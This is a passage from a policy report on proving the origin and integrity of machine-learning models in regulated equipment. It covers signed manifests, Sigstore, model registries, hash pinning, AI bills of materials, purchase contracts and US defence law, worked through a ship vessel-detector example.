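| weights.bin | 41.8 million weights | 7c1e90ab | e25d4f18 |
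| preprocessing.json | Image size and colour settings | 19f4b6d2 | 19f4b6d2 |
| classes.txt | Names of the objects it can detect | a803c57e | a803c57e |

At four bytes per weight, the first file has about 167 million bytes. The effect of changing a byte depends on its position. A weight of 0.5 is stored as the four bytes 3f 00 00 00, from most to least significant. Changing the first byte to 7f raises the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the detector will probably produce nonsense. Changing the last byte to 01 raises the weight to about 0.50000006, a difference no practical test would reveal. The file size stays the same in both cases, but the hash changes completely.

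At the yard, the signature on the manifest passes because nobody has changed the manifest. The comparison then fails on the first row, and the tool rejects the model. Red Hat demonstrated a similar failure by deleting a configuration file from a signed copy of an IBM model and rerunning the check, which reported a signature mismatch. The yard learns which file is wrong but cannot tell from the hash whether an attack or a faulty disk caused the change. It would have to ask for a fresh copy in either case.

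A cleverer attacker would also write the new hash into the manifest, but the supplier's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could sign the new manifest with a different key, and that signature would be mathematically valid. The yard would catch the substitution only if it had decided beforehand whose signature to accept.

A signature also protects only what is in the signed folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that publishers often leave unsigned because they expect to edit them later. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model ran would have prevented the attack, but signing only the weights did not protect the system's behaviour. The vessel detector's image settings would therefore have to be in the signed folder. If the supplier had written them into the application's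 code, the application would need a signature too. The tool also lets users exclude files from the check, so a certifier would need to see which files the supplier had excluded.

### Whose key signs the model

The format works with several kinds of key. The main difference between them is how the recipient finds out who signed.

| Arrangement | How the recipient identifies the signer | What the supplier must protect | Main weakness |
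|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation certificate | An issuer vouches that the key belongs to a named company | A private key in long-term use | A thief can sign as the company until somebody notices |
| Bare key pair | The supplier hands over its public key directly | A private key in long-term use | The key carries no name, and the parties must arrange its replacement themselves |
| Sigstore | A short-lived certificate names an account or an automated build system | The account or build system | Anyone who takes over the account can sign |

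Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the last arrangement. The training system proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with Google" buttons, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. Recipients can still check the model after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

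The log also helps expose an insider who signs a model in the company's name without permission, if somebody monitors the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing tool, leaves this monitoring to the companies that sign. Sigstore was still developing a program to automate it.

Sigstore and OpenSSF recommend the short-lived certificates as the default, and Maruseac calls support for older methods a stopgap. This is sensible advice for a small developer who would otherwise keep a private key on a laptop. A regulated equipment supplier would probably do better with an organisation certificate, keeping the private key in a dedicated hardware device. The certifier deals with the company, so a certificate in the company's name is more suitable than one tied to an employee's GitHub or Google account. Under E27, suppliers that sign software must already control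 access to their keys, so they could use the same staff and hardware for models. With an organisation certificate, the supplier also avoids announcing every release in a public log.

With bare keys, misuse of a stolen key could stay hidden for longer. A supplier could reduce this risk by running a private Sigstore service with its own log, which the signing tool supports. Bare keys make sense mainly between two parties who know each other, such as a supplier and a single shipyard that exchange the public key in person.

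IBM has already moved towards certificates. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, users check Granite models of version 4.2 and earlier against a Sigstore identity, which is an IBM email address. From version 5.0, they check a chain of certificates leading to DigiCert, a commercial issuer. IBM does not explain the change. It also tells users to compare the certificates' fingerprints with those on its website, which is necessary because DigiCert issues certificates to many other customers.

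Recipients also need a trustworthy source for the certificate. NVIDIA instructs users to download the model, the signature and the public certificate from the same NVIDIA service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. Suppliers of regulated equipment can easily avoid this by putting their certificate in the approval documents, where the yard and the surveyor can find it independently of the model.

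### Signed claims about tests and training

A signature on a manifest shows who approved a set of files. CoSAI wants developers to sign other statements about a model, which it sorts into three categories. An *integrity claim* gives the model's hash. A *provenance claim* describes the process and inputs that produced it. A *property claim* covers anything else, such as a test score. Each signature ties the statement to a named person, organisation or system.

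For the vessel detector, a signed record of the ResNet50 file and ship images used to make version 2.1 would be a provenance claim, and the detector's accuracy score would be a property claim. Other parties can also make claims. For example, the classification society could sign a statement that its surveyor witnessed the factory acceptance test.

These claims could fix a weakness in the ship rules, which rely on version numbers to link a test report to the software on board. A signed test result would contain the model's hash, so nobody could pass it off as the result for another file. Everyone who evaluated, secured or installed the model could confirm that they had worked on the same version.

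A signature does not make a claim true. CoSAI leaves it to recipients to decide which signers to trust, and expects them to trust a signer less after a false claim. That may be enough for a product recommendation service, which can replace a bad model in an afternoon. With steering equipment, people might discover a false claim only after a collision. A certifier would still have to examine the evidence before approval, as it does now.

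Training records could work in a similar way. Sharif's draft defines a signed fingerprint for a collection of training documents. The developer hashes each document, then combines the hashes in stages until a single value remains. Using this method on the detector's images would let the supplier show later that a particular image had been in the training set, but not that its label was correct.

The current signature format is not ready for all this. It records file hashes and reserves space for other information. Maruseac said in July 2026 that each signature file could hold only one type of claim, so a model with a long history might need tens of extra files. OpenSSF plans to combine these files in version 2 but had not yet decided how. One option was a text file with a separate claim on each line, but somebody could delete a line.

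In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the project's GitHub page, ralphbean argues that the model's signature should not cover the other claims, because a security scan or audit added a year later would then invalidate it. Recipients should instead guard against deletions with a policy that lists the claims they require and who must have signed them. An equipment rule could easily include such a list. The method works for claims that the supplier wants people to see, such as a passed test. But if a laboratory signed a claim that the model had failed, the supplier could delete it and the recipient's policy would not detect the deletion, unless the laboratory also had to report to the certifier.

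### Chaining signatures along the supply chain

One signature is not enough when several companies have shaped a model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that data providers, original developers, adapters and operators each need to vouch for their own part. CoSAI addresses this by chaining the signatures, which is the second of its three maturity levels. The first level is a simple signature on the model, and the third adds detailed claims that software can check against an organisation's policy.

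For the vessel detector, a chain could look like this:

| Party | What it checks | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of ResNet50 | Its own training output | The original files, with hash A |
| Company that adapts the model | The publisher's signature on A | The detector, with hash B, and a claim that B came from A and the ship images |
| Equipment maker | The adapter's signature on B | The converted detector, with hash C, and a claim that C came from B and a named conversion tool |
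| Classification society | The equipment maker's signature on C, and the test results | A claim that C passed the factory acceptance test |

The surveyor on board would only need to compare the installed files with C. If the publisher's original file later proved malicious, the equipment maker could search its records for A. Neither company would have to share its training data with the other, because the claims need to contain only hashes.

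ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, works through a similar chain for an ordinary company. A developer signs a model and uploads it to a public site, which adds its own signature. The company's security team checks the earlier claims and signs the model, and a quality team adds its test results. The server that finally runs the model first checks for the approval of both teams. The security team may throw away earlier claims it no longer needs. In regulated equipment that would cut the link to the original developer, so a rule would have to say which claims suppliers must keep and for how long.

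A chain also has a gap wherever a contributor didn't sign its work. If the publisher of ResNet50 never signed the file, whoever adapts the model can record the hash of the downloaded file, but the hash doesn't show where the file came from. CoSAI accepts that companies will often receive models without full records and will need a fallback. For safety-critical equipment, the fallback could be extra testing or refusing to use the model.

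The links between the hashes are also only statements by the companies that sign them. A company that adapts models could start from a different model and falsely claim that it had used A. Conversion has the same problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a company that quantises a model can validly sign its own altered version, so its signature does not tie that version to the original. If a company makes a false claim, the chain records the claim and the company's name, which is useful in a lawsuit or investigation but may come too late to protect the crew.

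### Adoption by late 2026

NVIDIA has the largest established programme. Since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge, and NVIDIA explains how to check them with the free OpenSSF tool. Its worked example uses DashCamNet, a dashboard-camera detector similar to the models a vehicle supplier might adapt. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature protects the model during download but not between training and publication, the period that worries CoSAI.

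Kaggle, a Google site for sharing data and models, has tried a different approach, described in OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). The site signs a model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This requires no effort from the developer, but the signature proves only what Kaggle received. OpenSSF called the system a prototype in July 2025. A year later, Maruseac said that Kaggle's upload software generated signatures and its servers verified them.

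Hugging Face matters more for the ResNet50 example, and individual publishers there decide whether to sign their models. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on the site, and IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports the same for every version of Granite 4.0. Ralphbean notes that Hugging Face does not sign the models it receives, and that OpenSSF hopes to persuade it to start.

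Hugging Face does offer an older kind of signature. According to its *Signing commits with GPG*, developers can sign each change to their files, and the site marks the change as verified if the signature matches a key in their account. This shows who made a change, but does not give the user a signed manifest to keep with the model. Early research suggests that few developers used it. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders also had trouble checking the signatures because Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which also measured signing rates on the site, therefore had to rely on the site's own verification results.

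These figures are old and predate the OpenSSF format. No count appears to exist of how many public models now have an OpenSSF signature, or of how many users check one. Some large publishers clearly sign their models, but a rule requiring the original developer's signature could exclude much of what is on Hugging Face. A rule requiring only the equipment supplier's signature would be far easier to meet, because the supplier can sign whatever it delivers without waiting for anyone else.

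The signing software is still changing. Sigstore labelled version 1.1.1 of the signing tool "Alpha" in October 2025, and in November 2026 IBM still called model signing experimental and warned of changes that might break compatibility. The first stable release, in April 2025, had already caused problems for early users who had adopted a test format, according to Maruseac. A regulator would be wise to require a signed manifest in general terms and leave the exact format to a technical standard, which is easier to revise.

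Signature checking has made less progress than signing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined how cloud servers load models and found that operators still have to set up signature checks themselves. Red Hat sells an add-on that checks a model before the server starts, but the operator must tell it which models to check. Kliukovkin proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used program for running models, and its developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. Maruseac likewise described automatic checks in PyTorch as a future feature. An equipment maker that wanted its product to refuse an altered model would therefore have to build the check into its own software.

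## The view that only models from a controlled registry should be used

A valid signature shows who approved a model, but not how carefully they examined it. Supporters of a registry want somebody to check every model before engineers can build with it, and to keep the approved files in one controlled store.

The main official support comes from cybersecurity agencies in eight countries: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate published the first version of their guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), alone. That version recommended hashes and signatures for models, but not a registry. The joint revision of March 2026 added the registry advice, although the Directorate's web page still gives 16 October 2025 as the date of first publication.

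In two sentences, the agencies say that organisations should keep a registry of specific model versions that they have "verified, tested, and approved for use", and should verify and test each new version before approving it. The agencies do not say who should approve a model, which tests it must pass or how to store it. They also left the registry out of their summary of the March 2026 changes.

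The joint text is advisory and leaves organisations to decide which measures to prioritise, based on their own assessment of the risks. It covers AI in general rather than specific equipment such as steering gear or infusion pumps. A company could follow it fully and still let its engineers use models from outside the registry.

### The case for making the registry the only route

The independent researcher Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, offers an argument for the stricter rule. He asks when an institution can defend letting an outside file, such as a model or a piece of software, into its systems. His answer is that the controls on the file must be at least as strong as its power to affect those systems. He scores four things from 0 to 3:

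- *A*, authority: how much the file can affect once it is in use
- *I*, identity: how exactly the institution knows which file it has
- *G*, entry route: how well the institution controls the way files come in
- *R*, revocation: how quickly and completely it can withdraw the file

Direct use is defensible if min(*I*, *G*, *R*) ≥ *A*. Only the lowest of the three control scores counts, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a company may know a file's exact hash but not know which products contain it.

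A detector that feeds a ship's steering control would probably score 3 for authority. On Brandes's scale, the ways of obtaining its model might then score as follows:

| How the supplier obtains and tracks the model | *I* | *G* | *R* | Lowest | Shortfall from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public download by name, with no list of where it is used | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Public download with a checked signature and hash, and manual recall | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
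| Registry with enforced approval, and manual recall | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Registry with enforced approval, and fast central recall with records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Signing improves the identity score but leaves the shortfall unchanged, because the file still arrives by an uncontrolled route. A registry that controls the route also falls short if the supplier has to recall the model ship by ship. A detector that only draws boxes on a screen would have less authority and could pass with weaker controls, much as E22 sets fewer requirements for category I systems.

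Brandes's scores are rankings, not measurements, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about them. He has not yet tested the rule against a large set of real decisions. He also wrote about company computer systems, where withdrawing a file is usually much easier than on a ship.

### From quarantine to withdrawal

Suppose a developer at the supplier asks for ResNet50. The registry's staff download it to an isolated computer and hold it in *quarantine*, where nobody can build with it. The eight agencies recommend isolation for outside data, but it makes just as much sense for models, since some model files can run code when a computer loads them.

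The staff then scan the files for malicious code and check that the file format cannot carry any. A clean scan is weak evidence of safety. The agencies warn that it can be hard to verify how well scanning tools work, and that malicious models have passed the security checks of popular sharing sites.

The next step is to test whether the model works. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a paper on non-functioning quantised language models in public registries, points out that download counts do not establish reliability. It also cites research in which about 100 carefully chosen examples were enough to estimate a model's accuracy on a full test. With 100 randomly chosen images, a result of 80.9% for ResNet50 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Such a test would expose a broken file but not a slightly damaged one. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 6,000 images.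 The agencies add that the organisation must protect its test data, because a comparison with poisoned data would be worthless.

If the results are good enough, a named person approves the model. The record should contain the hash, the source, the test results and the permitted uses, because a model that is good enough for a display may not be for steering. Engineers can then fetch the file by its hash. The supplier also has to block its engineers' computers from public model sites so that they can get models only from the registry.

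The supplier trains the detector from this file and quantises it, which produces new files with new hashes. These files need their own tests and approval. The approval of ResNet50 is little evidence that they are safe, since training could have introduced a fault or included a poisoned image.

Later, researchers may discover that the original ResNet50 file was malicious. The registry would mark it as *withdrawn* and block further downloads. Brandes stresses that revocation also requires the supplier to find every use of the file, clear stored copies, rebuild the affected products and show that the old version is gone. Rebuilding the detector would mean retraining it from a different model and testing it again. The registry should keep the withdrawn file where investigators can examine it.

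### Why a name is weaker than a hash

A version name such as "v2.1" is a label attached to a file, and whoever controls the label can move it to another file. The documentation for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, distinguishes these movable labels, called tags, from digests, which are fixed hashes of the content.

Attackers have exploited movable labels in ordinary software. *Tags move, so lock what your build pipeline runs* (Heaton, 2026) describes a March 2025 attack on a popular tool for software projects on GitHub. The attacker pointed all the tool's version labels at malicious code. Projects that referred to the tool by label then ran that code and printed their passwords and keys in their build logs, although nobody had changed the projects' own files.

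A similar attack hit Trivy, a security scanner, in March 2026. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) reports that the attackers moved most of the version labels on two of Trivy's components, and that researchers later estimated the wider campaign exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials. A model registry that fetched its scanning tools by name could be vulnerable in the same way, so a registry should pin the hashes of its tools as well as its models.

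A request by hash would have failed or returned the original code in both cases. Requesting by hash also protects against a stranger who takes over a model name that its owner has abandoned. It is stricter than checking only who signed a model, which, as Kliukovkin points out, would accept any model that party had ever signed.

Fixing one hash does not fix everything the file depends on. Heaton notes that a component can call others by label, and those labels can still be moved. Some models need code from their repository, and Brandes says users must fix and verify that code too. People need readable names, so a registry will normally keep a list that matches names to hashes. Anyone who can edit that list can do the same damage as someone who moves a label.

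### Packaging models like other software

Companies already have registries for *containers*, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Most containers follow a shared format called OCI, in which each package has a manifest that lists every part with its hash and size.

ModelPack applies this format to models. It is an open specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software. According to *ModelPack*, a set of conference slides, a tool turns each model file into a separate part of the package, lists it in the manifest and uploads the package to a registry. For the vessel detector, the weights, image settings and object names would each have an entry in the manifest. Because the manifest contains the hash of every part, an approver can identify the whole package by the manifest's own hash.

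The ModelPack format is becoming easier to use. CNCF's *Advancing AI model interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026) reports that Docker's model tool can now package models in this format as well as Docker's own. Existing OCI registries can store both, so a supplier that already has a registry for its software may not need to buy another.

But packaging a model with ModelPack does not help anyone judge it. ModelPack treats model files as opaque and carries only part of the information about them (CNCF, 2025), so the registry would still need a separate record of the training data, tests and approval.

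### Where the check takes place

An approved hash protects nothing unless some program compares it with the file that arrives. Kliukovkin's July 2026 study looked at where this can happen in KServe, the program for running models on Kubernetes. He compared four ways of delivering a model to a server:

| Delivery method | Program that fetches the model | Keeps a copy for the next start | A check before start-up can tie the approved hash to the delivered files |
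|---|---|---|---|
| Container running beside the model server | Container software | Yes | Yes |
| Container package attached as a read-only disk | Kubernetes | Yes | Yes |
| Container package that KServe downloads | KServe | No | No |
| Loose files from cloud storage or Hugging Face | KServe | No | No |

With the first two methods, Kubernetes has the package's hash before it starts anything, and the same system then fetches exactly that package. With the other two, KServe downloads the files after Kubernetes has made its decision. Somebody could replace the files in between, so the check has to happen during the download. Kliukovkin found that enforcement of signatures at this point "remains manual". The first two methods are not automatic either, because operators have to request the package by hash, and current checking tools need special configuration to read the hash of a package attached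 as a disk.

He also measured delivery time on a single cloud server, using packages of 2, 14 and 140 gigabytes, each made of a tiny working model padded with random data. He ran each test ten times, or five times for the largest size, and reported the median. He tested every method except the KServe download of a container package, which was still under review.

Once the server had a stored copy, the attached-disk method started a 140-gigabyte model in 11.7 seconds. Loose files took 40.7 minutes because KServe downloaded them again. The container package was slower on first delivery, taking 76 minutes compared with 39 for the loose files, because the container software handled all the data twice, first writing the package to disk and then unpacking it.

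Checking the hash of a 140-gigabyte file added less than 0.1% to the time if the program computed the hash during the download. Computing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the server had to read the whole file again. At the same rate, a separate check of the 167-megabyte vessel detector would take about a second and a half, so a supplier of small models can't reasonably object that hash checks are too slow.

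Kliukovkin wrote the code for one of the methods he tested, although he published his data and test programs so that others could repeat the work. He did not measure delivery across several servers or the overhead of checking signatures. His results come from a cloud server, and a ship's computer may not have Kubernetes to compare the hashes. The supplier could check hashes when its engineers fetch models and build a release, but it would need other software to repeat the check on board.

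### Objections to a registry

A single store is an attractive target, because an attacker who breaks in could reach every product that draws on it. *AI4DVault*, by Sabane and Bissyande, lists this among the threats to its proposed shared registry for AI projects in developing countries. The registry stores each file under its own hash, so an intruder who alters a model such as ResNet50 creates a different entry and leaves the approved one intact. Adding a malicious file to the approved list would work better. To prevent this, the person who approves a model could sign the entry with a key kept outside the registry. Public sites are also single targets, and far more companies depend on them. However, Sabane and Bissyande have not finished building their system, so it has no record of withstanding attacks.

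An insider could approve a bad model, and colleagues might trust it more because it came from the registry. Sabane and Bissyande would require several people to authorise sensitive operations and would log every access attempt. These measures make it harder for a dishonest employee to act alone and help investigators afterwards, but they are less useful against honest mistakes. If somebody has poisoned a model to misbehave only when it sees a rare pattern, two approvers who read the same test report will probably both accept it. A registry is therefore better at preventing someone from swapping an approved model for another than at detecting a model that was malicious when it arrived.

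Small suppliers may struggle with the cost of running a registry. Storage is cheap, since 100 versions of the vessel detector would take up less than 17 gigabytes. The larger expense is staff time for testing and approval, and a firm with five engineers may not have a second person qualified to approve a model. Such a firm could use a commercial catalogue instead. Brandes cites Microsoft's Azure service, where models from Hugging Face must use a safer file format and pass a security scan before customers can import them. The supplier would still have to test whether the model recognises ships in fog. None of these proposals includes a cost estimate, so it is hard to tell how many small suppliers a rule would drive out.

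An outage could also block an urgent repair, for example if the supplier discovers that version 2.1 misses small fishing boats but the registry is down when it tries to send version 2.2. Kliukovkin proposes that a model should not start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crashed checking program. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the check by deleting the signature. He accepts that an attacker who controls the storage could then stop the model from starting.

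That trade-off suits a cloud service better than a ship that relies on the detector to avoid collisions. Equipment could instead refuse the new version and keep running the last approved one, unless the approved one is dangerous. Sabane and Bissyande's design includes spare copies of important files and a way to verify signatures offline, which would also help equipment that keeps its own copy and rarely connects. A rule could allow emergency releases if two named people approve them and full testing follows. It would need to limit these releases tightly, because an attacker could fake an emergency.

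### Who should run the registry

The eight agencies address organisations that develop or use AI, so their advice most naturally describes a registry that each company runs for itself. An equipment maker knows what its product has to do and can test models for that, and it can keep its weights secret from competitors. But the maker has a commercial interest in approving its own models, particularly when a delivery is late. A certifier could counter this by inspecting the registry's records and repeating some of the tests, much as classification societies already check suppliers' procedures under E22.

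A registry run by a regulator or certifier would be more independent of the sale. Its operator could also find problems that no single maker can see. If a public ResNet50 file turned out to be malicious, the operator could search every supplier's models for it at once. But the operator would hold many companies' trade secrets, and a break-in or backlog would affect all those companies. Suppliers might also treat the operator's approval as proof that a model is safe in any product, when the tests covered only one use.

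The certifier could do much of this without holding the files. Makers could keep their own registries and send the certifier the hash of each approved model, the hash of the model it was built from, and a list of the products that contain it. A hash is only 32 bytes long and does not reveal the weights. The certifier could then identify affected ships within minutes of a warning, provided the makers had truthfully reported which model each approved model was built from.

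## The view that buyers should set the terms by contract

A shipowner can require a signed model from a controlled registry in its purchase contract, without a new rule from IACS or the IMO. An airline or a hospital can do the same. Supporters of this approach would leave the safety rules unchanged and let buyers decide how much proof of a model's origin they want.

### The case for purchasing terms

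Contracts can change faster than rules. A buyer and a supplier can agree a new clause in the weeks before they sign, whereas the European Commission's proposal would have an IMO sub-committee work on standards for AI in bridge equipment throughout 2027 and 2028. A buyer can ask for a defence against a new attack on model files the month after researchers publish it.

Buyers can also fit a contract to the product. The owner of a ferry that crosses fishing grounds at night might want the hash of every new detection model before it is installed, and a test of the model on small unlit boats. An owner buying a model that predicts when to order bearings might only want to know which public model it came from. A general rule would have to treat both products alike or sort them into categories.

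The third argument is about liability. The supplier chose ResNet50, hired the labelling company and ran the conversion, so it can usually prevent tampering at lower cost than the owner can. If it has promised that its records are accurate and agreed to pay when they aren't, it has a reason to check them. ARI, a US advocacy group, makes a similar argument about defence purchasing in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. It expects procurement requirements to give vendors a market incentive to design for security. However, ARI lobbied for the provision it praises, and it wants a government buyer to impose the terms, which differs from leaving each buyer to negotiate alone.

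### The clauses lawyers recommend

Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a US law firm's advice to manufacturers, begins with an AI tool that inspects products on a production line and starts missing defects after the vendor updates the model. Without a record of the model and its changes, the manufacturer may be unable to tell whether the cause is ordinary loss of accuracy, corrupted training data or a tampered file.

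Foley recommends six clauses. For the vessel detector, they would work roughly like this:

1. The supplier lists the models, datasets, software, outside services and update mechanisms in the product. If it wants to keep some details secret, it can deposit them with a third party, have an outside firm review them, or disclose them under stricter confidentiality.
2. The supplier documents where the model came from, how it retrained and tested it, what the known limitations are, and how it protects the files from tampering.
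3. The supplier updates these records when it retrains the model or changes important data, and warns the owner before a material change reaches the ship.
4. The supplier promises that the records are materially accurate and complete, and reports compromised components. If wrong records contribute to a failure, the owner can audit the supplier.
5. The supplier obtains the same information from its own subcontractors, such as the labelling company.
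6. The owner uses the records in risk assessments and accident investigations, and the contract settles how long the supplier keeps them and who verifies them.

The third clause would help with a weakness in E22, which leaves much of the decision about prior approval to the supplier's own impact analysis. The owner would at least hear about a retrained detector before it arrived. The fifth clause would not bind whoever posted the free ResNet50, so the supplier would have to examine that file itself.

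None of the six clauses specifically requires a hash or a signature. An owner who wants proof that version 2.1 is installed on the ship would need another clause that states the hash of each delivered model and lets a technician compare it with the hash of the installed file. Foley also warns that a vendor's own statements may not be strong enough evidence for high-stakes litigation or a forensic investigation.

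### The G7's fields for an AI bill of materials

Buyers can now base the list in the first clause on the minimum elements for a software bill of materials for AI, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in the other six countries issued the document with the European Commission. Its 50 fields, in seven groups, are all voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that completing them could also help companies meet some documentation duties under the EU's AI Act.

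| Group | Fields | Hash, origin or signature |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | Author, version, format name, format version, author's signature, tool name, tool version, generation context, timestamp, dependency relationship | Signature on the list; the last field can show that one component derives from another |
| Whole system | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, inputs and outputs, intended application area | Producer of the system |
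| Models | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, inputs and outputs, training, licence, external references | Hash and producer of the model; the description includes earlier models |
| Datasets | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence | Hash and origin of the data |
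| Infrastructure | Software, hardware | None |
| Security | Controls, compliance, policy information, known vulnerabilities | None |
| Performance | Security metrics, operational performance | None |

The model hash is the most useful field for telling one file from another. But the G7 group accepts a hash of the weights, the model file or some other related file, so a supplier could hash the weights and leave out the image settings. An author who doesn't have the file can enter "unknown".

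The fields on origin are looser. The producer field can hold several names, including the companies that pretrained and fine-tuned the model. The earlier model goes in the description, where an entry as vague as "fine-tuned from ResNet50" would probably be enough. The G7 document gives ResNet as an example of an architecture, which does not identify particular weights. A careful supplier could give the downloaded ResNet50 file its own entry and hash, and link the detector to it through the dependency field.

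There is no field for a signature on the model, and the only signature covers the list. A signed list that contains the model's hash still ties the list's author to that exact file, much as a signed manifest does. But the author may not be the model's producer. If a consultant compiled the list, the signature shows what the consultant stated, which the supplier may never have confirmed.

The group also considered a field for how much an AI system decides by itself but left it out, partly because safety requirements in some countries may cover this. The field would have helped a surveyor distinguish a detector that draws boxes on a screen from one that steers.

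Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software bills of materials until July 2025, liked many of the groups but told Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* that many were "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations. A clause that asked only for "a G7 bill of materials" could lead to arguments over whether a supplier had filled in a field properly. Hashes are an exception, since anyone with the file can recompute them. They are also becoming normal for other software. In July 2026, ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's cyber security centre, and its partner agencies added component hashes and an author's signature to the minimum list for ordinary software.

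### CycloneDX, SPDX and an entry for the detector

The G7 fields describe what to record, but a supplier still has to put that information in a file the buyer's software can read. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Foley considers both mature for ordinary software but says standards for AI lists are still evolving. CycloneDX added support for AI models in version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX in version 3.0 (2024).

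Part of an entry for the vessel detector might look like this. The supplier's name and the hashes are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Information | Entry | Place in CycloneDX | Place in SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | vessel-detector 2.1 | name, version | name, packageVersion |
| Supplier | Example Marine Ltd | supplier | suppliedBy |
| Hash of the weights | SHA-256, 7c1e90ab | hashes | verifiedUsing |
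| Earlier model | ResNet50 from PyTorch, SHA-256, 52d8c3f0 | pedigree, under ancestors | a separate item, linked by descendantOf |
| Training data | 50,000 labelled ship images | modelCard, under datasets | a separate item, linked by trainedOn |
| Known limitation | Few images taken at night | modelCard, under considerations | limitation |

In CycloneDX, the supplier can put ResNet50 inside the detector's own entry, which keeps the list for a single product compact. In SPDX, ResNet50 and the detector are separate items joined by a named link, which takes more work to read but suits a fleet owner who wants to find everything derived from one bad file. A CycloneDX file can also contain its own signature, whereas SPDX users generally sign the finished file separately.

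Either format would serve a shipowner. The choice matters less than whether the supplier fills in the hash of the earlier model. A file can be valid in either format without that hash, so the contract would have to require it.

### Weak buyers and private terms

All this assumes that the supplier agrees. A navy or a large container line can take its business elsewhere. The owner of one small cargo ship who needs a replacement radar from a maker with thousands of customers will probably get the maker's standard terms, which may limit liability to the price of the radar. On a new ship, the owner often contracts with the yard and the yard with the supplier, so the yard must then negotiate the owner's demands with the supplier.

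Protection would vary from buyer to buyer. Two ships in the same strait could carry the same detector under different contracts. If researchers found that its ResNet50 file was malicious, one owner might be told the next day and the other never. A collision would also harm passengers and crew who had no say in either contract.

Normally, nobody outside the deal would check it either. Commercial contracts are usually confidential, so a supplier could break the same promise to ten owners without any of them knowing about the others. A classification society could find the pattern only if its rules gave it a reason to ask. Liability gives the supplier an incentive, but compensation comes after the accident, and only if the supplier can pay and the owner can prove what went wrong. This is a serious objection to replacing safety rules with contracts, but a weaker one to using contracts in addition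 to those rules.

### The US defence route

The US Department of Defense has the bargaining power that a small shipowner lacks, and in December 2025 Congress told it to use that power to secure the AI it buys. The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework that covers supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", and "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems".

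To make this binding on contractors, the Secretary "shall amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or take other similar action". The Supplement, known as DFARS, contains the department's purchasing rules. Congress defined the technology broadly to include "numerical parameters (including model weights)", training data, source code and the software used to test the system.

The law would therefore cover a contractor that sold the navy a vessel detector, along with the detector's weights. It would not cover the publisher of the free ResNet50 unless the publisher also had an agreement with the department, so the contractor would have to deal with the downloaded file. It is unclear how strict this duty would be. Congress wants to prioritize the most capable AI systems, match security to the national security risk, and consider the downsides of slowing development, so a small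 image detector may end up with light requirements. Section 1513 does not mention signatures, registries or bills of materials.

The companion provision, the US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), concerns the department's own use of AI. It called for a department-wide policy within 180 days on threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks. It also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on the security of the department's AI, including the risks of models from companies in "foreign countries of concern".

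Progress is hard to judge from public sources. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that Section 1513 sets a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a status update but none for the framework itself. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets*, an opinion article, noted that the date had passed but did not say whether Congress had received the update. There also appears to be no public confirmation that the August report was delivered.

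Meanwhile the department has suspended part of a system that Congress wanted it to build on. Section 1513 calls for the framework to extend existing ones where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information on their computers. Phase I relies largely on contractors assessing themselves. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have used outside assessors much more widely.

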